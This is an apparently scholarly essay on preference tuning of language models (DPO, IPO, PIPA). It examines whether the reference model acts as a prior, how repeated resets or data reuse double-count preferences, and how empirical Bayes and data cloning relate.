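This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The second term is an offset, a known number added to the prediction without a fitted coefficient. Liu and colleagues likewise describe the model as a classifier with a fixed slope and no bias term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the loss as a negative log-likelihood in which the KL constraint is only implicit, through the reference model. DPO minimizes this loss, so it is a maximum likelihood method. It lacks the further term, log p(r), that a Bayesian method would include to make some reward functions less plausible than others before any data arrive.

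The reference model does not indirectly supply a prior over preferences either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can represent every reward function up to a constant for each prompt, whatever the reference model. The reference model therefore doesn't rule out or favor any preferences.

Suppose that 80 of 100 labelers prefer A to B. The best fit is a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39, whichever reference model is used. With β = 1, a reference model that writes A and B equally often gives a policy that favors A by 4 to 1. A reference model that favors B by 9 to 1 gives a policy that still favors B, by 9 to 4. Both policies imply that 80% of people prefer A, so the reference model affects how often the policy writes each response but not the estimate of people's preferences.

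The second policy writes the less popular response 69% of the time. Wills and colleagues based their measure of success on this feature of DPO. They count how often the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability relative to the other than the reference model does, and they warn that a high score doesn't establish that the outputs have improved. Both responses can even become less likely while their ratio shifts toward the preferred one.

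This assumes a policy flexible enough to fit any reward. A real network has limited capacity, starts at the reference weights and trains for a limited time, so its fitted rewards will stay closer to zero than those of the exact optimum. These restrictions can act somewhat like a prior over rewards, but they come from the architecture and training schedule, and nobody chose them to express a belief about human preferences.

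### One pair, judged once

The lack of a prior over rewards matters most when all the available comparisons favor the same response. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a case where people always prefer one response to another. Bradley-Terry can assign a preference probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite, and the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability for every positive β. They conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more one-sided.

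Small samples of labelers are often unanimous, even though the wider population seldom is. If 80% of people prefer A, five labelers will all choose A about a third of the time, and a sample of one is always unanimous.

Suppose a pair is judged once, in favor of A, and A and B are equally probable under the reference. The DPO loss is 0.31 when the reward gap is 1, 0.0067 when it is 5, and 0.000045 when it is 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. At β = 1, a gap of 5 leaves B with a probability of 0.7%. At β = 10, the same gap leaves B with 38%, and the gap must reach 50 to bring B down to 0.7%. A larger β therefore raises the gap needed to make B improbable, but the loss has no minimum at any β.

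A posterior over rewards would behave very differently from a maximum likelihood estimate. Starting from a flat prior on the share of people who prefer A, one verdict for A raises the expected share from 50% to 67%, and a hundred verdicts, all for A, raise it to 99%. The maximum likelihood estimate is 100% in both cases. The result of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore holds even for a single verdict, where its conclusion is least reasonable.

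It is less clear how much this matters in practice. If gradient descent adjusts the log-odds of this one pair directly, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Once the gap is large, each further unit takes nearly three times as many steps as the last, so early stopping leaves it finite, and β does affect where it stops. The same network also scores every pair, so if labelers judged similar pairs in opposite ways, it can't give all of them huge gaps unless it memorizes them individually. The InstructGPT labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, so such conflicts should be common. But a large network can memorize many pairs, and most preference datasets contain only one judgment for each.

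Reward models face the same problem in principle, since their best fit to a one-sided pair is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that developers in practice regularize the reward model and leave it underfitted, which keeps the final policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. In Wills and colleagues' newer analysis, the best predictor is also infinite when the preference is certain, because it is the log-odds of the true preference. Their approximation results assume that this case has probability zero, and their finite-sample guarantees apply to scores clipped at a maximum size.

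Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. It uses the probability that a response wins, which can't exceed 1, whereas the DPO objective effectively uses the log-odds of winning. This restores the effect of the penalty. For the single pair, training aims for a fixed shift of 1/(2β) in the log-odds between A and B relative to the reference, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.65 at β = 1 and by a factor of 148 at β = 0.1.

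But IPO doesn't supply the missing prior either. A hundred unanimous verdicts for A produce the same shift as one, 1/(2β), because the loss is an average over the data and the average is the same. IPO limits the shift however much evidence there is, whereas a prior over rewards would limit it strongly when the evidence is weak and hardly at all when the evidence is strong. An analyst could set such a prior by hand or, as in hierarchical models, estimate it from many related comparisons.

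### PIPA and the prior as a constraint

A different probabilistic account of DPO gives the reference model another role. *PIPA* (prior-informed preference alignment; Wang, Li and Liu, 2025) starts with individual responses, each labeled good (c = 1) or bad (c = 0), and estimates p(y|x, c = 1), the distribution of good responses. Maximum likelihood for this distribution alone is SFT on the good examples and ignores the bad ones. Bad examples become informative only if the distributions of good and bad responses are linked, and PIPA links them with a constraint that the analyst assumes to be true.

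One version, PIPA-M, requires the good and bad responses, mixed in the right proportions, to reproduce a fixed prior model. This is the averaging rule from Ortega's joint distribution, and here the signal c is real because it is a recorded label on an actual response. The constraint also limits how far the policy can move from the prior. If 20% of the prior model's responses take a certain form, and half of all its responses are good, that form can make up at most 40% of the good ones.

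The other version, PIPA-N, requires only the *bad* responses to follow the prior model. Wang and colleagues prove that DPO belongs with this version. DPO amounts to assuming that bad responses follow the reference model and that good and bad responses are equally common, then using maximum likelihood to identify the good response in each pair. Pukdee and colleagues reach a compatible result without a reference model. They show that if winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions, the Bradley-Terry reward is the log of the ratio of the winners' distribution to the losers'. Replacing the winners' distribution with the policy and the losers' with the reference model gives DPO's implicit reward at β = 1. Wang and colleagues' proof also has no β, although they ran DPO with β = 0.1.

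On this account, the reference model describes the responses people reject, which makes it hard to see as a prior that the feedback updates. The choice of reference also becomes an empirical question, because one can check what the rejected responses look like. The account conflicts with the practice of fitting the reference to the winning responses when the original SFT model is unavailable.

Wang and colleagues' own experiments don't meet the assumption. They trained an SFT model for three epochs on the correct solutions in a dataset of mathematics problems, then used it as the prior for both versions of PIPA while training on correct and incorrect solutions from the same dataset. With paired data and a DeepSeek model, PIPA-N solved 80.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 68.4% for DPO. Wang and colleagues then built the priors the theory requires by training further on all solutions for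 PIPA-M and on incorrect ones for PIPA-N. Accuracy fell slightly in each case, by as much as two points on the harder MATH benchmark. They suspect that a few epochs weren't enough to learn these distributions. They may be right, but the results so far show that the method's success doesn't depend on using the correct prior.

In PIPA, "prior" means information held fixed during the fit, which no amount of preference data can revise. Neither of its constraints is a prior over rewards. If the dataset contains one good and one bad response to a prompt, a sufficiently flexible model fits both labels best by giving the bad response zero probability, as DPO does.

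## What it means to count the same preferences twice

The worry about double counting rests on five claims.

1. The reference model acts as the prior in preference tuning.
2. A prior must not already contain the data that will update it.
3. Developers fitted the reference model to the same preference data that they then use for tuning.
4. The tuned policy is therefore more concentrated than the data warrant.
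5. The extra concentration does harm.

Claim 1 is correct as algebra but less accurate as an interpretation, because the reference model is a distribution over responses rather than over possible preferences. The conclusion therefore can't be carried over directly from statistics and has to be worked out again for policies. Whether claim 3 is true depends on the pipeline. It is true when developers who lack the original SFT model first train a reference model on the winning responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend. It is usually false when the reference is a base model, because that model learned from text that existed before anyone judged the pairs. The other three claims depend on what goes wrong when the same data are used twice.

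### Conditioning twice and multiplying twice

In the coin example, someone who hears about the same four tosses a second time has learned nothing and should stay at 63%. Loredo's general rule gives this result because its likelihood factor takes account of the data already used. When the "new" data are the old data, that factor is 1 under every hypothesis, so the probabilities don't change. *On Econometric Inference and Multiple Use of the Same Data* (Holcblat and Grønneberg, 2018) shows in general that a Bayesian who correctly applies the rule to the same data a second time gets the first posterior back.

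An analyst who counts the data twice multiplies by the original likelihood, p(D|H), a second time, when the correct factor is p(D|H, D) = 1. The original likelihood would be correct for four new tosses that happened to come out the same way. Double counting therefore gives the posterior that would be right for two independent datasets with identical contents, which for the coin is 74%.

In *Climate Models, Calibration and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) illustrate the mistake with a detective who finds an earring and some hair at a murder scene and concludes that a rich lady visiting the manor is the most likely killer. That conclusion already reflects the earring and the hair, so the detective can't cite them again to become more confident. If this evidence is four times as probable when the lady is guilty as when she is innocent, it should multiply the odds of her guilt by 4. Counting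 it twice multiplies the odds by 16.

The same distinction applies to the acceptance event that turns a reward into evidence. Learning twice that a response passed one acceptance test is the same as learning it once. Multiplying by the acceptance probability a second time requires the response to pass a second, independent test. In the three-response example with β = 1, the acceptance probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1 then become 0.02, 0.14 and 1. The two operations agree only when every acceptance probability is 0 or 1, because squaring changes any other probability. A filter that removes every text containing a forbidden word can therefore run repeatedly without double counting.

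Using data more than once isn't always double counting in this sense. *Rejoinder* (2008), a reply to critics of a method for checking hierarchical models, points out that computing both the mean and the variance of a posterior doesn't use the data twice, because both numbers describe the same distribution. Training for several epochs, or passes through the same preference pairs, is similar because the DPO loss is an average, so repeating every pair doesn't move its minimum. (More epochs can still move the policy further if it hasn't reached the minimum, or if there is no finite minimum.) Reusing the pairs becomes double counting when the result of one fit serves as the reference model for the next.

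### One measurement as both prior and likelihood

The simplest example of claim 4 is a single measurement x of an unknown quantity, with a normally distributed error of variance 1. An analyst who starts from a flat prior gets a normal posterior centered on x with variance 1. Its 95% interval runs from x − 1.96 to x + 1.96, and over many measurements this interval contains the true value 95% of the time.

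Suppose the analyst takes this posterior as the prior and multiplies by the same likelihood again. For normal distributions, the reciprocals of the variances add, so the new variance is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, and the interval shrinks to x ± 1.39. But x is no closer to the truth. Its error still has variance 1, so the nominal 95% interval contains the truth only about 83% of the time. If the analyst counts the measurement ten times, the interval is x ± 0.62 and contains the truth only 46% of the time.

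A second real measurement would also halve the variance, but it would move the center to the average of the two measurements. The error of that average does have variance one half, so the shorter interval would contain the true value 95% of the time.

If the starting prior is flat, double counting leaves the best guess at x and distorts only the stated uncertainty. An informative prior makes the best guess move too. For example, if the analyst starts from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the best guess is x/2 when the measurement is counted once and 2x/3 when it is counted twice. For language models, this shift matters more than the distorted uncertainty, because a policy isn't used to read off confidence intervals, but its outputs depend directly on how much weight the reward gets relative to the reference model.

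### What repeated resets do to a policy

Suppose developers train a policy all the way to its optimum, make the result the new reference model, and train again with the same reward and the same β. The first round gives the reward-tilted distribution, here called π₁. The second round applies the same tilt to π₁:

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( 2r(x, y)/β ).

After K rounds with a reset between each,

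π_K(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( K r(x, y)/β ).

K rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/K, because K/β = 1/(β/K). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for training with a fixed reward model. In the three-response example with β = 1, the probability of the third response rises from 0.20 to 0.53 after one round, about 0.80 after two and 0.99 after five. A single round at β = 0.5 gives the same probability as the two rounds at β = 1. Each round's penalty measures only the distance from the latest reference model, so the objective doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total.

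The formula also covers DPO with a sufficiently flexible policy. DPO fits the same reward gaps whichever reference model it starts from, so if each new run on the same pairs uses the previous run's policy as its reference, it applies the same shift again. In the earlier case, 80 of 100 labelers prefer response A to response B, and the reference model writes both equally often. With β = 1, the first run gives a policy that favors A by 4 to 1. A second run raises this to 16 to 1, and a third raises it to 64 to 1. The policy then writes A 98% of the time, although the estimated share of people who prefer A is 80% in all three runs.

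### Sharpening and error amplification

Suppose instead that the second run uses 100 new labelers, and that 80 of them also prefer A. The policy again ends up at 16 to 1, even though the developers used each judgement only once. If they had pooled the judgements of all 200 labelers and run DPO once, they would have got 4 to 1.

So this sharpening comes from the reset, not from reusing the preferences. A fitted reward estimates a fixed quantity, and more data makes the estimate more accurate without making it larger. A reset adds the full second estimate to the first. Log-likelihoods also add across datasets, but their sum should grow because it measures the accumulated evidence.

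The problem can also be described as a failure of coherence, a property Carmona and Nicholls (2020) discuss in *Semi-Modular Inference*. An update rule is coherent if it gives the same answer whether the data arrive all at once or in independent blocks. Building on work by Bissiri and co-authors, Carmona and Nicholls write a belief update as choosing the distribution that minimizes expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. The preference tuning objective has this form, with −r/β as the loss. The update is coherent when the total loss is the sum of the losses from the separate blocks. Preference tuning breaks this condition because the reward fitted to two pooled blocks is roughly the average of the rewards fitted to each, while two rounds of training apply their sum.

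Reusing data has a separate effect on the errors. The fitted reward is r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the sampling error, the part that would change with a different sample of labelers. Two rounds on the same data add up to 2r + 2e, doubling both the reward and the error. Two rounds on different data add up to 2r + e₁ + e₂. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically only √2 (about 1.41) times as large as one of them.

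For the 100 labelers, the fitted reward gap is log 4, or 1.39, with a sampling error of about 0.25. The table gives the range that the policy's odds would fall into for 95% of samples of labelers if 80% of the whole population prefers A.

| Training | Typical odds of A to B | Sampling error in the log-odds | Range of odds in 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at β = 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
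| Two runs at β = 1, same labelers | 16 to 1 | 0.50 | 6 to 43 |
| Two runs at β = 1, new labelers in the second | 16 to 1 | 0.35 | 8 to 32 |
| Two runs at β = 2, same labelers | 4 to 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| Two runs at β = 2, new labelers in the second | 4 to 1 | 0.18 | 2.8 to 5.7 |

In the last two rows, developers double β to allow for the second round. If both rounds use the same data, each applies half the tilt, and together they equal one ordinary round at the original β. If the second round uses new data, the two rounds together apply the average of two independent estimates, which is as accurate as a single estimate from all 200 labelers.

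Reuse leaves the errors the same size relative to the reward. In both same-labeler rows, the reward gap is about 5.5 times its sampling error, as it was after one run. With new labelers, the ratio rises to 7.8. Double counting therefore makes the policy act more strongly on an estimate that is no better than before. Claim 4 should be narrowed to say that reuse makes the policy as concentrated as two rounds on separate datasets would, without the accuracy that the second dataset would have added.

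Real cases often lie in between. If the errors of the two estimates have correlation ρ, the combined error is √(2 + 2ρ) times that of one estimate. When half the pairs in the second round also appeared in the first, ρ is about 0.5 and the factor is 1.73. New pairs help only with sampling error. If labelers consistently overrate long answers, both estimates contain the same bias, and two rounds double it even when every pair in the second round is new.

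Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the averaging case in detail because many of their algorithms update a policy hundreds of times and penalize each update for departing from the previous policy. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) proved in *Leverage the Average* that this penalty implicitly averages the successive estimates of how good each action is, so estimation errors average out instead of accumulating. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) notes that the errors cancel only under specific conditions, for example when each error is zero on average given the ones before it. A constant penalty also weights all errors equally, even though the early ones are typically the largest.

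*StaQ* (2025) raises a doubt closer to double counting. Successive estimates often come from overlapping datasets and reuse the same neural network, so their errors are correlated and may not cancel. In the paper's experiments in simple environments, the weighted average of recent errors did fall below the latest error as training went on, so some cancellation still occurs when the overlap is partial. But preference tuning with one fixed reward model is the extreme case, where the errors are identical in every round and averaging removes none of them.

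### Data cloning and tempering

Some statisticians count the same data many times on purpose. In data cloning, which ecologists use widely, the analyst applies Bayes' rule again and again with the same likelihood. Wheeler, Abkemeier and Ionides (2025), in *Iterating marginalized Bayes maps for likelihood maximization*, write the result after m rounds as

posterior_m ∝ likelihood^m × prior.

This is the K-reset formula with hypotheses in place of responses. The ratio of any other hypothesis's likelihood to the highest likelihood is less than 1, so its m-th power shrinks towards zero as m grows. Eventually all the probability collects on the maximum likelihood estimate, and the prior no longer matters. The method lets analysts find that estimate with software built for Bayesian models, which helps when direct maximization is difficult.

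*An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning* (Campbell and Lele, 2013) describes data cloning as pretending that K people independently repeated an experiment and all got identical results. The cloned posterior is too narrow by a known amount, so multiplying its variance by K recovers the sampling variance of the estimate. In the measurement example, ten copies give a variance of 0.1, and multiplying by ten restores the original variance of 1 and the 95% coverage. Counting the data K times therefore doesn't distort the stated uncertainty if the analyst knows K and corrects for it.

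Cloning can't override the prior where the data don't distinguish between hypotheses. Campbell and Lele use this to test whether the data determine a parameter. In a model of nylon production, they used up to 1,000 clones and four very different priors. Four of the six reaction parameters came out the same whichever prior they used, while the other two still depended on it. Similarly, as K grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward, but if several responses tie, it divides its probability among them in the reference model's original proportions.

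The spread of a posterior over hypotheses only expresses uncertainty, and analysts who clone their data can still calculate it after the posterior collapses. When a policy collapses, however, its answers become less varied. Developers can recover some of that variety by going back to the original reference model and training with a larger β, but not by rescaling a single reported number.

Data cloning is an extreme form of tempering, which means raising a likelihood to some power η before multiplying it by the prior. Carmona and Nicholls call η the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian update, while a larger η gives the data more weight and a smaller η gives them less. Double counting corresponds to η = 2. In the measurement example, the posterior variance under a flat prior is 1/η. After K rounds, the policy's tilt is exp(r) raised to the power K/β, so more resets and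 a smaller β both increase the exponent.

Statisticians who temper a likelihood usually want η below 1. When a model is partly wrong, the ordinary posterior can give the data too much weight, and reducing that weight can improve predictions. Carmona and Nicholls stress that analysts should choose η by an outside criterion, such as accuracy on test data, rather than put a prior on it and apply Bayes' rule. Double counting instead raises η unintentionally.

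This makes claim 4 harder to defend for policies than for measurements. The measurement has a correct exponent, 1, and a correct coverage, 95%, but a policy has no such standard, because developers mostly choose β by trying several values. If they are already counting preferences repeatedly when they do this, the value they pick may compensate for it. For a 1-billion-parameter model, for example, Ackermann and colleagues tried values of β from 0.03 to 0.08 without resets, but from 0.2 to 0.4 with them.

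### Whether the extra tilt does harm

Ackermann and colleagues also provide a test of claim 5. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so they could measure the true reward. They trained a smaller reward model on 278,496 pairs judged by the gold model and kept it fixed while the policy trained, so every round after a reset counted the same judgements again.

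One run used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and another used β = 0.06 without resets. By the formula, five rounds at 0.3 should match one at 0.06. At step 1,200, the trained reward model gave the two runs fairly similar scores, as predicted. But the gold reward was considerably higher in the run with resets, and no single value of β without resets matched it. Lowering β in steps, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding reset, narrowed the gap without closing it.

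The formula can't explain this difference, because it gives both runs the same optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to the path training takes. Long training within each round tends to settle where small changes to the policy hardly affect the reward, and they find that the reward model is more accurate there. The next round then starts where the scores are more trustworthy.

Resets helped three of the four models substantially. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's own rose from 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty to 78.1% with resets. For the fourth model, it stayed at about 82%. On a second task, following general instructions, resets did slightly better than the ordinary penalty for the smallest model, slightly worse for the middle one, and worse for the largest (49.2% with resets, 52.8% with the ordinary penalty).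 Adding resets to DPO on the summaries changed the results by less than two percentage points in either direction.

Counting the same preferences repeatedly therefore doesn't always do harm, and one can't infer harm from the sharper optimum alone. But these experiments don't measure the harm from reuse itself. Measuring it would require another run with the same number of resets and the same β, but with new preference pairs in each round.

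### The dispute over using data twice

Claim 2 has also long been disputed. The philosopher John Worrall argues that we can't use the same fact both to build a theory and to support it. *Error and Inference* (2011), a review of the book in which Worrall makes this argument, agrees that a Bayesian should in principle use the data only once, to form a posterior over everything unknown. It adds that in practice analysts often work through a sequence of posteriors, each shaped by earlier decisions that already drew on the data.

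Holcblat and Grønneberg regard reusing data as unavoidable in fields such as economics, where nobody can rerun history and researchers have published many studies of the same few databases. They cite the Bayesian statistician James Berger, who conceded that the objection to priors that depend on the data can't be refuted on strictly logical grounds. They develop a different theory of inference for such fields because neither Bayesian nor standard frequentist theory can justify the reuse.

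One of the sharpest arguments about using data twice was over a method Murray Aitkin proposed in 1991. Bayesians compare two models with a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities the models gave to the data. For a model with unknown parameters, that probability is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so the choice of prior can strongly affect the result. Aitkin's posterior Bayes factor averages the likelihood over the posterior instead, which makes the prior matter much less. But the posterior already includes the likelihood, so the method uses the same data twice.

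*Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past*, a Bayesian Spectacles post by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, shows the problem by comparing a general law, such as "all ravens are black", with a rival model in which the share of black ravens could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After n black ravens and no others, the ordinary Bayes factor in favor of the law is n + 1, which grows without limit. The posterior Bayes factor is (2n + 1)/(n + 1), which never exceeds 2, so even infinitely many black ravens would raise the probability of the law only from 50% to 67%. This happens because the rival model is fitted to the same ravens it is then tested on, and after fitting it predicts almost nothing but black ravens.

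The example is a little more complicated than simple double counting. After five black ravens, the posterior Bayes factor is 11/6, or about 1.83. That would be the correct factor for five *further* black ravens. Multiplied by the factor of 6 from the first five, it would give 11 for all ten. Aitkin's method treats the first five ravens as if they were the second five, and leaves out the factor of 6. Here reuse makes the evidence for a true law look too weak, whereas in the measurement example it made the analyst too confident. The direction of the error depends on which part of the calculation uses the data too early.

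Dudbridge (2023), in *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests*, partly defends using the data twice, arguing that the objection has force only once there is an agreed standard to show how the result is distorted. Dudbridge's standard is a Bayes factor whose prior came from a separate dataset of the same size. Against that standard, the posterior Bayes factor favors flexible models by a predictable amount. In a regular normal model, the logarithm of the model's average likelihood is too high by half the number of parameters, and one can subtract this. The correction removes the average bias but not the problem in the ravens example, where it raises the ceiling only from 2 to about 3.3. A known correction can still be valuable, as dividing by K is in data cloning, but it fixes only the quantity it was derived for.

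Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, argues that using the same data twice is sometimes legitimate and sometimes not. A researcher who tests many factors and reports only the impressive correlations has misused the data, because something would probably have looked impressive even with no real effects. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. But measuring a table with a ruler also uses the same data to form and support a hypothesis about its length, and this is legitimate. Mayo distinguishes the two cases by severity, which requires that the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Measuring the table meets this requirement, but reporting only the impressive correlations does not.

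Mayo therefore distinguishes the actual error rate from the rate an analyst computes while ignoring the reuse. The 95% interval with 83% coverage is an example of this difference. Her criterion also applies when developers check a tuned model. If a reference model has already learned from a set of preference pairs, its agreement with those pairs is a poor test of whether it has learned what people prefer, since a model that had only memorized them would agree just as well. *Rejoinder* describes a similar weakness in checks that compare a model with the data used to set its parameters. Because the parameters have already been adjusted to fit those data, any conflict between the model and the data looks smaller than it is.

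Steele and Werndl defend reuse more broadly, against climate scientists who held that data used to calibrate a model can't also confirm it. They argue that, by Bayesian standards, one likelihood calculation can properly both calibrate and confirm. One study they discuss used past temperature records to estimate the effect of aerosols, small particles that mostly cool the climate. It also used those records to compare models that include both natural and human influences with models that include only human ones. The records favored the models with both influences and narrowed the range of plausible aerosol effects. In the Bayesian reconstruction, each model version starts with a probability that doesn't yet reflect the records, and the likelihood is applied once. Fitting a reward model to preference pairs and then using its scores to tune a policy is likewise not double counting in itself.

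They do call it a mistake to multiply a likelihood ratio by itself, as the detective did. People can do this unwittingly when the evidence has already shaped the prior. Their remedy is to use the evidence once, starting from the probabilities one would have held without it, even if those are hard to estimate. This doesn't necessarily require separate data. The detective has to imagine what she would have believed before finding the earring, but developers who kept a copy of the model from before it learned from the preference pairs can use that copy as the reference.

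## Empirical Bayes and priors learned from the data

Steele and Werndl's remedy for double counting is to start from the probabilities one would have held without the evidence. Statisticians who use empirical Bayes instead deliberately estimate the prior from a dataset and update it with the same dataset, and they usually get better estimates than they would without a prior. This works when the dataset covers many similar groups, because each group's prior then comes almost entirely from the others. Developers who fit a reference model to their preference pairs might defend this as empirical Bayes, but the defense depends on whether preference data meet the method's requirements.

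### Estimating a prior from many groups

Suppose 100 schools try the same coaching course, and each measures how many points the course adds to test scores. School i's result x_i is its true effect θ_i plus a normally distributed error with variance s². Statisticians call estimating all the true effects the normal-means problem.

The obvious estimate of θ_i is x_i itself. As Willwerscheid and Stephens (2021) recount in *ebnm*, Stein proved in 1956 that, with three or more groups, some other estimates have an expected total squared error that is never higher, whatever the true effects, and is sometimes lower. James and Stein published a formula for such estimates in 1961, and Efron and Morris later showed that a slightly modified version follows from empirical Bayes.

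The empirical Bayes argument adds an assumption about how the true effects vary, for example that they follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². This distribution is the prior for every school. Nobody knows μ and σ² in advance, but the results contain information about both, because their variance is the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the errors. The maximum likelihood estimates for n schools are

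μ̂ = (1/n) Σ x_i

σ̂² = max{ 0, (1/n) Σ (x_i − μ̂)² − s² }.

Subtracting s² removes the part of the spread that the errors produce. The maximum is there because a variance can't be negative. For example, if each error has a standard deviation of 10 points, s² = 100. If the 100 results have a mean of 5 and a variance of 125, the estimated prior has mean 5 and variance 25.

Bayes' rule then gives each school the estimate

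μ̂ + ( σ̂² / (σ̂² + s²) ) × (x_i − μ̂).

Here the fraction is 25/125, or 0.2, so a school with a measured gain of 25 points gets an estimate of 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9. Statisticians call this pull towards the common mean shrinkage. If the assumptions hold and the estimated prior is accurate, shrinkage reduces the average squared error from 100 to 20.

A prior learned this way can also help with a group that contributed no data to it. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) used 326,060 results that earlier researchers extracted from medical abstracts published between 2000 and 2018. Each result is a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Significant results are more likely to appear in an abstract, so Chen and colleagues fitted the prior only to z-scores with an absolute value of at least 2.1, where they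 assumed that the chance of publication no longer depends on the score.

They then applied this prior to a 2019 abstract about a trial on preventing infection by a drug-resistant bacterium. The trial's z-score was −2.22, and they concluded that an estimate between −1.49 and −1.39 would have a lower expected squared error. They put the chance that an identical trial would again find a significant effect in the same direction at only 31% to 33%. Since the original trial was not among the 326,060 results, this analysis uses no data twice.

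### How far a group shapes its own prior

The school with a measured result of 25 points helped set the mean and variance used to shrink that result. An analyst can check how much this matters by estimating the prior again from the other schools alone. The table shows this comparison for datasets of different sizes, all with a mean of 5 and a variance of 125.

| Number of schools | Estimate using a prior from all schools | Estimate using a prior from the others |
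|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 2.1 |

With 1,000 schools, the double use makes almost no difference. With eight, the one high result accounts for 40% of the total squared spread. The other seven results vary less than expected from their errors alone, so leaving out the high result makes the estimated σ² zero, and the estimate for the high-scoring school becomes the average of the other seven. With a single school, the fitted prior is a point at that school's result, and the method gives an estimate of 25 with no uncertainty.

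A fully Bayesian analysis avoids the problem. It puts a further prior on μ and σ² and averages over all their plausible values, whereas empirical Bayes uses a single best estimate. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (Ignatiadis and Kankanala, 2026) uses a result by Datta to show that the estimate for each group is then exactly what one would get by learning the prior from all the *other* groups and updating it with the group's own result. Each result therefore enters its own group's estimate only once, and the analyst doesn't have to leave it out by hand when learning the prior.

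They also prove that the best-known plug-in method, which allows the prior to have any shape, is inadmissible for two or more groups. This means some other method never has a higher expected error and sometimes has a lower one. No method beats the fully Bayesian estimate in this way.

### Treating the estimated prior as known

Even when no single group has much influence, the fitted prior is still only an estimate. A full account of the uncertainty about one group has two parts:

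Var( θ_i | all data ) = E[ Var( θ_i | x_i, prior ) ] + Var[ E( θ_i | x_i, prior ) ].

The outer E and Var run over the priors that are plausible given the data. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew the prior. The second term, which plug-in intervals leave out, is how much the estimate would vary from one plausible prior to another.

For the school that measured 25 points, the first term is 20, which gives a 95% interval of 9 ± 8.8. With only eight schools, a rough calculation puts the second term at about 6, which would widen the interval to 9 ± 10.

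Statisticians have long known about this, but Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, remarks that applied work typically ignores it. The paper describes two early corrections. Morris (1983) suggested widening the interval to resemble one from a full Bayesian posterior. Laird and Louis (1987) proposed a bootstrap, in which the analyst simulates many new datasets, re-estimates the prior from each, and uses the variation among these priors to widen the interval.

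A dataset from Rubin (1981) shows that the uncorrected intervals can fail badly. Eight American high schools ran experiments on coaching for the SAT, a college entrance test. The estimated effects of coaching ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. Willwerscheid and Stephens fitted a prior that could combine a single point with a normal distribution around it. The best fit put essentially all the probability on one point, at about 7.7, so every school received that estimate and a 95% interval with no width. Willwerscheid and Stephens call these intervals useless for practical purposes. They advise using a fully Bayesian method to get sensible intervals here.

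The prior collapsed because the eight results have a variance of about 95, while their errors alone would produce about 145 on average. Zero is therefore the most likely value for the standard deviation of the true effects, but other values fit nearly as well. A standard deviation of 5 points, for example, would make the data only about a quarter less probable. The plug-in method uses only the most likely value and ignores the others.

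Larger datasets usually give less extreme results. In simulations with 1,000 groups, Willwerscheid and Stephens found that 90% intervals from most types of prior contained the true value 90% to 95% of the time, but intervals from the prior with no restriction on its shape did so only 79% to 89% of the time. They suggest this is because the fitted prior consists of a few separate points, which understates the uncertainty. A more flexible prior can therefore give less reliable intervals even though it fits the data better.

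### Coverage in the Opportunity Atlas simulations

Ignatiadis and Kankanala tested the same issue at a realistic scale with data from the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from each US Census tract fare as adults. They used 15 outcomes for children whose parents were at the 25th percentile of national income. The outcomes covered three measures (average household income rank, incarceration, and the chance of reaching the top fifth of household incomes) for each of five groups (all children, Black children, white children, Black men and white men).

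For each outcome, they fitted distributions to the published estimates, drew a "true" value for every tract from those distributions, and added noise that matched the tract's published standard error. They repeated this 500 times per outcome. Since they knew the true values, they could count how often each method's 95% intervals contained those values.

Depending on the outcome, intervals from a plug-in method called CLOSE contained the true value between 50.2% (incarceration among white men) and 88.6% (income rank of Black children) of the time. The fully Bayesian intervals contained it between 94.5% and 98.4% of the time and were typically only 10% to 20% wider, though the increase was 54% for incarceration among white men.

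The two methods' point estimates, however, were almost equally accurate. Both methods closed between 81% and 99% of the gap in squared error between the raw estimates and the best possible ones, and their shares never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points. Ignoring uncertainty about the prior hardly affected the estimates but made the intervals far too narrow.

Some of the shortfall has other causes. CLOSE also fits a prior made up of separate points, and its developer recommended it for estimates, not for intervals. Both methods assumed that the distribution of true values has the same shape for every tract. This was false in the simulations, although it did little harm to the Bayesian intervals. Coverage was worst where the true values varied little compared with the noise. The estimates there depend heavily on the prior, so errors in the prior matter most.

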